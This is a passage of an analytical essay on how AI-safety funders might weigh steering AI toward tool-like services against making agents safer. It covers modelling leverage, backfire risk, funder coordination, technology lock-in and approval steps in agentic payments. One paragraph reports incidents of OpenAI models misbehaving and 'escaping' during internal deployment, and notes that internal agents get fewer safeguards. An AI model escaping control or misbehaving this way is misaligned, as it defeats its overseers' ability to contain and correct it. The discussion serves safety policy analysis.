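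Mixed portfolios are common advice for other catastrophes too. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making sure some people survive and recover. They conclude that spending significant amounts on all three is usually best.

A catastrophe has to get past every layer of defence to cause extinction. As *Defense in depth* explains, if the total risk is the product of the chances of getting past each layer, halving any one of those chances halves the total. A layer that already works well can therefore deserve as much attention as a weak one, if funders can reduce the chance of getting past either one by the same proportion.

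Steering doesn't fit this rule exactly, because a services world has dangers too. With the 94-to-6 split in the example, the total chance of catastrophe is about 36%. Halving the probability of an agentic world would cut this to about 25%, while halving the chance of catastrophe within an agentic world would cut it to about 19%. If the two improvements cost the same, funders should choose the second. Steering would be as effective only if services were completely safe.

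### What it is worth to measure leverage

Funders who don't know how effective steering is can often use their average estimate. For a fixed division of the budget, the chance of a good outcome rises in proportion to the fall in *p*, so if high and low effectiveness are equally likely, the expected result is the same as for effectiveness halfway between them. But funders can do better if they find out how effective steering is before dividing the money.

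Suppose *p* is 0.8 − *m*√*x*, and *m* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Funders who never learn the value of *m* should act as if it were 0.2 and spend 12% of the budget on steering. If they knew the value, they would spend 3% when *m* is 0.1 and 33% when it is 0.3. This would raise the average chance of a good outcome by about 0.4 percentage points, a gain worth between 4% and 5% of the budget.

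No study will give a perfect answer, so a funder should spend less on one than a perfect answer would be worth. But comparing how much autonomy companies give their products before and after a change in the law would cost far less than 4% of a large foundation's budget. Such a study is most valuable when plausible answers would lead to different grants. A funder who would spend about 3% of its budget on steering regardless of the result should skip the study and make the grants.

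### Work that pays in both worlds

Some safety work is useful whether AI stays a service or becomes an agent. If a project raises the chance of a good outcome by the same amount in both cases, its value doesn't depend on *p*. Funders can support it without predicting which case will occur or estimating how much they can influence that.

Suppose one project would make a good outcome ten percentage points more likely in an agentic world but do nothing in a services world, while another would make it nine points more likely in both. If the probability of an agentic world, *p*, is 0.8, the specialised project is worth eight points and the general one nine. If steering cut *p* to 0.55, the specialised project's value would fall to 5.5 points, while the general project's would stay at nine. The general project also doesn't reduce the value of steering, because it leaves the gap between the two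 worlds' chances of a good outcome unchanged.

Protection against misuse is probably the best example of work that helps whether AI stays a service or becomes an agent. Hospitals and power companies need secure computers whether an attacker uses an AI service to write malicious code or tells an agent to carry out the whole attack. Similarly, faster detection of new diseases would help against an engineered virus in both cases, and against natural outbreaks.

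Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend measures that reduce whole classes of risk. They suggest research to uncover unknown dangers, and they note that restricting access to dangerous information can hinder many kinds of malicious groups. They would also address conditions that weaken every defence, such as bad global governance. A government agency that could investigate serious AI accidents would be a similarly broad measure, since both services and agents can cause such accidents.

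Some projects, such as research on better approval screens, both make agents safer and help influence whether AI stays a service or becomes an agent. Funders should add these two benefits together, since the total may justify a grant that neither would justify alone.

Almost any research might be useful somewhere, so it is easy to claim that a project helps in both worlds. Funders should ask for a specific benefit in each world and a rough estimate of its size. With *p* at 0.8, a general project that is equally useful in both worlds must be more than 80% as effective for agents as the specialised work it would replace to be the better choice.

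### The size and timing of the budget

In the example, the total budget is fixed, so every dollar spent on steering comes out of other safety work. Jones instead asks how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income a year. In most of the cases considered, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if people give no weight to future generations. The best amount is zero only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

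A larger budget would not make steering much easier to justify. If the budget in the example doubled, the threshold for the same sum would fall only from 0.32 to 0.30 points. Further safety spending would achieve less, which favours steering, but the money already spent would have made agents safer, so there would be less reason to avoid them. Raising more money for safety is probably still good for other reasons.

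Timing may matter more. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool for deciding when funders should spend. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, the community was spending at most 3%. Their results are about spending in general and don't show how to divide it, but the case for spending quickly is probably stronger for steering than for most other safety work.

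Once laws, contracts and habits have settled how much autonomy AI gets, spending can do little to change it, but research on agents stays useful as long as people use them. Economists also see value in keeping options open when new information is on the way. For example, banks might find it hard to stop using agents after dismissing the staff who used to make the decisions. A temporary limit on agents would let people learn more before making a choice they couldn't easily reverse.

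Doing safety research early has advantages too. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that initially gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan finds that extra safety research should come early relative to customer use, because the knowledge protects people from all later dangers. If the company took the extra computing power from customers at the right times, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another.

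The company could also take the computing power from capability research. Delaying more powerful models would give safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it would prolong the danger at each level and make customers wait for better services. In the baseline case, it is better to take the computing power from customers if they would get more than 63.5% of the total once rapid progress ended. That threshold is the same in both risk scenarios, because a higher risk makes safety research more valuable wherever the computing power comes from. However, whether a funder should try to steer depends directly on how dangerous agents are compared with services.

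## Where planning on influence can go wrong

The case for paying to keep AI a service depends on how much a funder can lower the probability that AI becomes an agent. Funders can easily misjudge this, and most of the likely mistakes lead them to overestimate their influence.

### What would happen without the funder

A funder who adjusts a forecast for the effect of its own campaign will count that effect twice if the forecast already includes it. Suppose a panel of forecasters puts the chance of an agentic world at 80%. Some of them probably expect new liability laws and campaigns for human control, and have already lowered their figures to allow for these. Without such efforts, the panel's figure might have been 85%. A funder who plans to pay for one of the campaigns, and expects it to cut the chance by five points, may subtract five from 80 and plan for 75%.

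The funder should instead ask what the probability would be if it spent nothing on steering and everyone else responded as they normally would. If it gives $2 million of a campaign's $10 million, it might claim a fifth of the five points, or one point. But if other donors would have replaced $1.5 million of the gift, the funder has added only $500,000, which raises the probability by a quarter of a point if every dollar is equally effective.

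A community can also overestimate its influence by adding up its funders' claims when a campaign needs every donor. Suppose three funders each give $3 million to a campaign that will fail with less than $9 million. Each can truthfully say that the campaign would have failed without its money, so each can claim all five points. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to give after the other two have committed. But the three claims add up to 15 points, which is three times the campaign's effect.

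Funders could ask forecasters how likely AI is to stay a service if a law restricting agents passes, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities might exaggerate the law's effect, because Congress is most likely to pass such a law when voters already distrust agents, and that distrust would hold agents back anyway. A better question is how the future would differ if the law passed by a single vote rather than failed by one.

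### How steering can backfire

Let *L* be the number of points by which a project lowers the probability of an agentic world if it works. If the project has a probability *q* of backfiring and raising that probability by the same amount, the expected reduction is

(1 − *q*) × *L* − *q* × *L* = (1 − 2*q*) × *L*

If *q*, the chance that the project backfires, is 0.25, the project is half as effective as it would be with no risk of backfiring, so it needs twice the leverage. In the budget model, the first 1% spent on steering would have to cut the probability by about two-thirds of a percentage point when it worked, instead of about a third. With *q* at 0.4, the project would need five times the leverage, and at 0.5 no amount would be enough. A backfire can also be larger than a success, and with *q* at 0.25, one three times as large would cancel the expected benefit.

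A law could backfire by leading companies to keep their best agents for themselves. If it required human approval of actions only for agents that companies sell, a company could sell a weaker product and use its most capable agent unsupervised in its own research. Kwon and Casper found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that rules for powerful AI concentrate on systems that companies release. The one federal bill they studied, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after a company released a system to outsiders. California's law covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

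Agents that a company uses internally can be riskier than its products. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to start training runs. These systems also help build later products. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents in which OpenAI's models misbehaved before the public could use them.

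In November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company had decided to do this with its whole next generation of models. Their reason was safety, not avoiding limits on autonomy, but the discussions suggest that a leading company can consider not selling its best model.

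Weak rules can also reduce safety by changing who pays for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each earns $1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays, in dollars, the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, for a total of one.

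Now suppose a regulator requires the second company's product to have at least 0.9 units of safety. The first company can get away with adding none, because the second must make up the difference. The second company earns $0.90 and pays $0.81, so it would still rather comply than leave the market. The first company's profit rises from $0.75 to $0.90, but the product becomes less safe. The regulator could restore the original level of safety by also requiring the first company to add half a unit.

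The model is about safety in general, not autonomy. But the developer of an AI model could similarly leave human oversight to the companies that build travel or banking agents on it, so a rule covering only those companies might achieve less than having no rule.

Limits can also send customers to less careful developers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that countries gain little by dropping safeguards to win a lead that soon disappears. This is a good argument against deregulation, but such a narrow gap also means that customers who dislike one country's limits may soon find a similar agent elsewhere. Abiri also warns that fear of a rival's dominance leads governments to abandon safeguards, so a campaign that emphasised how powerful agents will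 be could persuade a government to hurry.

Nobody can measure *q* precisely, but a funder can list the ways a project might backfire and redesign it to prevent them. For example, a bill could cover agents that companies use internally. Outsiders can examine such agents if companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Technical projects need a similar check because people disagree about whether safety work speeds up the development of agents.

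### Funders who wait for each other or disagree

Safety funders have no shared budget, so each may leave an expensive campaign to the others. Suppose a campaign needs three $2 million grants, and each of ten funders independently has a 30% chance of giving one. The campaign will get too little money 38% of the time and more than it needs 35% of the time. The funders could avoid both problems by making pledges that they pay only if the total reaches $6 million, and by accepting no more pledges once it does.

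Funders may also undo each other's work. One might spend $1 million on a campaign that lowers the probability of an agentic world by 0.4 points, while another spends $1 million on making agents easier for companies to adopt and raises it by 0.3. Together they would have spent $2 million to lower it by 0.1 points. If both also care about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, each might prefer that both grants go to hospital security instead.

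Such spending is not always a mistake, because a funder may think making agents safer is worth a small increase in their number. But funders should know each other's plans before they decide. A shared list of planned grants, showing whether each is expected to increase or reduce autonomy, would cost little.

### When a temporary push is enough

Work that would succeed now may fail in five years if most research and investment has gone into agents. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, analysed a similar problem in energy. In their model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they go where they expect more profit. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

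(*ηc*/*ηd*) × (*pc*/*pd*)^(1/(1 − *α*)) × (*Lc*/*Ld*) × (*Ac*/*Ad*)

Here *c* stands for clean and *d* for dirty. *η* is a scientist's chance of success, *p* is the price of the energy, *L* is the number of workers in the sector, *A* is how advanced its technology is, and *α* is the share of production income that goes to machines. The sector that is behind has higher prices, which attracts some research. But if clean and dirty energy are substitutes, the leading sector's larger market and better technology matter more, so research goes to the leader and it moves further ahead.

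A government can reverse this by subsidising clean research until clean technology is advanced enough to attract scientists without the subsidy, which can then end. A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes and the environment is still in good enough condition when the policy starts. If they are weaker substitutes, dirty production keeps growing even after all the research has moved to clean technology, so the government has to intervene permanently.

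Delaying a shift in research can set the weaker technology back by more than the length of the delay, because the leading technology keeps improving. Suppose dirty technology is twice as good as clean technology, and whichever one scientists work on improves by 2% a year. If all the research moves to clean technology today, it will catch up in 35 years. If the move happens ten years from now, the gap will have grown and catching up will take another 45 years from that point, so clean technology will draw level 20 years later. In one of the paper's calculations, where the two technologies are very close substitutes and the discount rate is low, a ten-year delay does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

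Like the dirty sector, agents attract much of the investment and can harm people who didn't choose them. But AI meets only some of the model's conditions.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The leading technology has the larger market | Probably in software, but not yet in consumer purchases |
| Progress in one technology does little for the other | Mostly not, because tools and agents use the same models |
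| The safer technology can replace the other with little loss | Unknown, and likely to vary between fields |
| Someone can redirect most of the research | Not safety funders, though governments might |

Tools and agents can be built on the same models, which matters most for timing. A better language model can improve both an adviser and an agent, whereas better oil drilling doesn't improve solar panels. Tools may therefore keep up with agents without any subsidy, so delay may do less harm than in energy. But research on tools also helps agents, so a temporary subsidy is less likely to give tools a lasting lead. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results still hold when clean and dirty technologies share some advances, provided that clean technology's progress depends mainly on earlier clean research once it is far ahead. Nobody knows whether this would be true of tools.

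In another version of the model, research makes dirty machines cleaner instead of replacing them, and support for that research has to be permanent. Guardrails and approval steps are likewise additions to agents, so funders should expect to keep paying for them or to need a law that keeps them in place. An earlier version of the paper is more encouraging about international competition. Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone may prevent a global disaster if the substitutes are close enough.

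### How people get stuck with a technology

*Power Couple?* (2026) asks why the world still depends so heavily on fossil fuels if policy can redirect innovation. One answer in earlier research is that power plants, regulations, skills and past investments support one another. AI may become hard to replace in a similar way, for example once banks have dismissed the staff who used to make decisions.

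*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) has a simple model of how this happens. Each person's benefit from delegating work to AI is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved, *n* is the number of people who delegate and *r* is the benefit of doing the same as each of them. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the skill to find them.

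For example, suppose *P*/*C* starts at 10 for delegating and is always 9 for doing the work with a tool, and *r* is 0.05 for both. Once 100 people delegate, *P*/*C* for delegating has fallen to 7, but each person gains 5 (100 × 0.05) from using the same method as the others, for a total of 12. Anyone who went back to the tool while the others kept delegating would get about 9, so nobody goes back. If all 100 went back together, each would get 14.

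A law or an industry standard can get everyone to change at once, but the standard is easier to choose early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between railway companies over track width. Funders can also keep alternatives available until people know more about them. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) argues that private firms may have less reason than others to preserve a variety of technologies, which supports giving some public or charitable money to non-agentic designs even when they seem unlikely to win.

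### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast can make itself accurate by changing what funders do. Suppose the chance of an agentic world is 90% if nobody steers away from it and 70% if funders do. Suppose also that funders think steering is hopeless when they hear a figure above 85%. They will give up if forecasters say 90% and go ahead if forecasters say 70%, so either forecast will be accurate. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both figures and saying which actions account for the difference.

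Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accuse people who predict superintelligence of making the first mistake. They argue that these people treat an assumption about the future as a constraint on policy, when they should treat it as an outcome they can promote or avoid. As one example of where the money goes, they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, directed to AI safety research focused on alignment.

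The logic is sound, but the spending doesn't prove that forecasts discouraged other work. A foundation could pay for alignment research because the danger is serious, even if it thought superintelligence was avoidable. Alarming forecasts can also make people act, as warnings about the ozone layer did. Researchers could test the effect by randomly giving policymakers or donors different forecasts and comparing how each group would divide a budget.

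The economist Anton Korinek warns against "techno-fatalism", the idea that blind technological and market forces decide our future. People who want to steer AI can make the opposite mistake and believe they have influence because they want it. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) observes that people in any field tend to overrate its relevance. Those who already consider it important are more likely to join, and they later feel that what they have spent years learning must matter.

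The same could easily happen to someone who has spent ten years campaigning for AI laws. A funder should therefore get estimates of leverage from people who won't receive the grant, and should write down in advance what result would count as failure. Technical researchers are similarly biased toward their own work, so a panel of only technical researchers would be no more neutral.

### Why one probability is too coarse

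Services and agents already coexist, and companies are adopting agents at different speeds. OpenAI found that companies in the top 10% for AI use generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical companies. A single probability of an agentic world doesn't show these differences or where limits would do the most good.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that agents will mostly work unsupervised in ordinary programming and a 45% chance that they will do so in running power grids, for an average of 70%. Suppose also that keeping people in charge would make a good outcome two points more likely in programming and 30 points more likely in power grids. A project that cuts the chance of unsupervised work by ten points in either area lowers the average to 65%, but it makes a good outcome only 0.2 points more likely if the area is programming, compared with three points if it is power grids.

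Funders should therefore ask separately about each field how likely agents are to act without approval, how much harm approval would prevent, and how far money could change the outcome. They should also ask who decides how often an agent pauses for approval. Stanford HAI, a university institute, points out that this is a design choice that the developer, the business using the agent or the end user may make.

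### The same reasoning applied to payments

In payments, a useful measure is the share of agents' spending that a person approves purchase by purchase. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), Google's payment protocol lets a user either approve an exact basket of goods, or approve general instructions and limits in advance and let the agent buy later. Businesses can combine the two approaches. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice by itself but needs two people's approval to pay $50,000 to a new supplier.

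Much of the caution in payments would exist without safety funders. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks warned about the risks of shopping agents in September 2026. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register and to verify what the user asked for, as Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains. Consumers are cautious too. In a survey cited in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. A funder should count as its own influence only the approval steps it adds to these.

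The survey also suggests that a tool is a close substitute for an agent in many purchases, since people can let AI find the best price and then buy the product themselves. That makes limits easier to keep. A tool is a worse substitute for a business that pays thousands of small invoices.

Some of the rules are still unsettled, which gives funders an opportunity. US law presumes that a consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account authorised its transfers, even those that exceeded the instructions. Mondaq says it is less clear when the company that provided the agent must pay. A US bill on consumer agents doesn't settle who bears such losses either, according to the law firm DWT (2026). UK payment rules require the payer to know the amount and the recipient, but Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes ways one check at the start might cover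 an agent's later purchases.

Technical standards for agentic commerce are also at an early stage. Google launched its protocol shortly before Stripe and OpenAI launched theirs (Consumer Reports, *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*). If one of these becomes the norm, its default settings could last for years. Better records would also help, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Signed records help only where merchants adopt them, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that they don't show whether the basket matched the request.

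Suppose agents will spend $500 billion a year, and people will individually approve 60% of that spending if funders do nothing. A $1 million project on standards raises this to 62%, or another $10 billion. If approval prevents $2 of losses per $1,000 spent, the extra approvals save $20 million a year. If the average purchase is $100 and each approval takes five seconds, users spend about 139,000 extra hours a year on approvals, worth $2.8 million at $20 an hour. The net benefit is about $17 million a year.

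If there is a 25% chance that the project backfires, doing as much harm as it would have done good, the expected benefit falls to about $8.6 million. It might backfire if users became so tired of approval requests that they gave agents broad permission in advance. The standard could reduce this risk by requiring approval only for large, unusual or irreversible payments.

This would be a good grant for a consumer charity. A funder concerned with catastrophes has less reason to make it, because most payment errors are small and many are reversible. That funder might care more about transfers between banks, or hope that regulators would copy a successful approval rule in fields where mistakes are more dangerous. This wider benefit is speculative, and the funder should estimate it separately.

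### What should change a funder's estimate

Many of the following observations will be possible within a few years. Each is more informative if the funder records its expectation beforehand.

| Should raise the estimate of leverage | Should lower it |
|---|---|
| Approval spreads faster in products that a new liability law covers | Companies respond to the law only with insurance, contracts or monitoring |
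| Officials adopt a limit that they had not planned before a funded group proposed it | The limit was already in the officials' first draft |
| A company keeps an approval step for a year after its main rival drops it | Companies drop the step within weeks of each other |
| Companies apply the same limits to their internal agents | The most capable agents stay inside companies with fewer limits |
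| Customers choose tools when prices are similar | Customers pay much more for agents that don't ask |
| Agents spread more slowly in a regulated place without growing faster elsewhere | Customers move to less careful suppliers |

Suppose a funder thinks spending the first 1% of its budget on liability work is equally likely to cut the probability of an agentic world by 0.6 percentage points or by nothing. The average cut is 0.3 points, just below the budget model's threshold of 0.32. The funder puts the chance of seeing approval spread faster in the products the law covers at 60% if the work is effective and 20% if it isn't. If it sees this, the probability that the work is effective rises to 75% and the average cut to 0.45 points, which is enough to justify the grant. If it doesn't, the average cut falls to 0.2 points and the money should go elsewhere.
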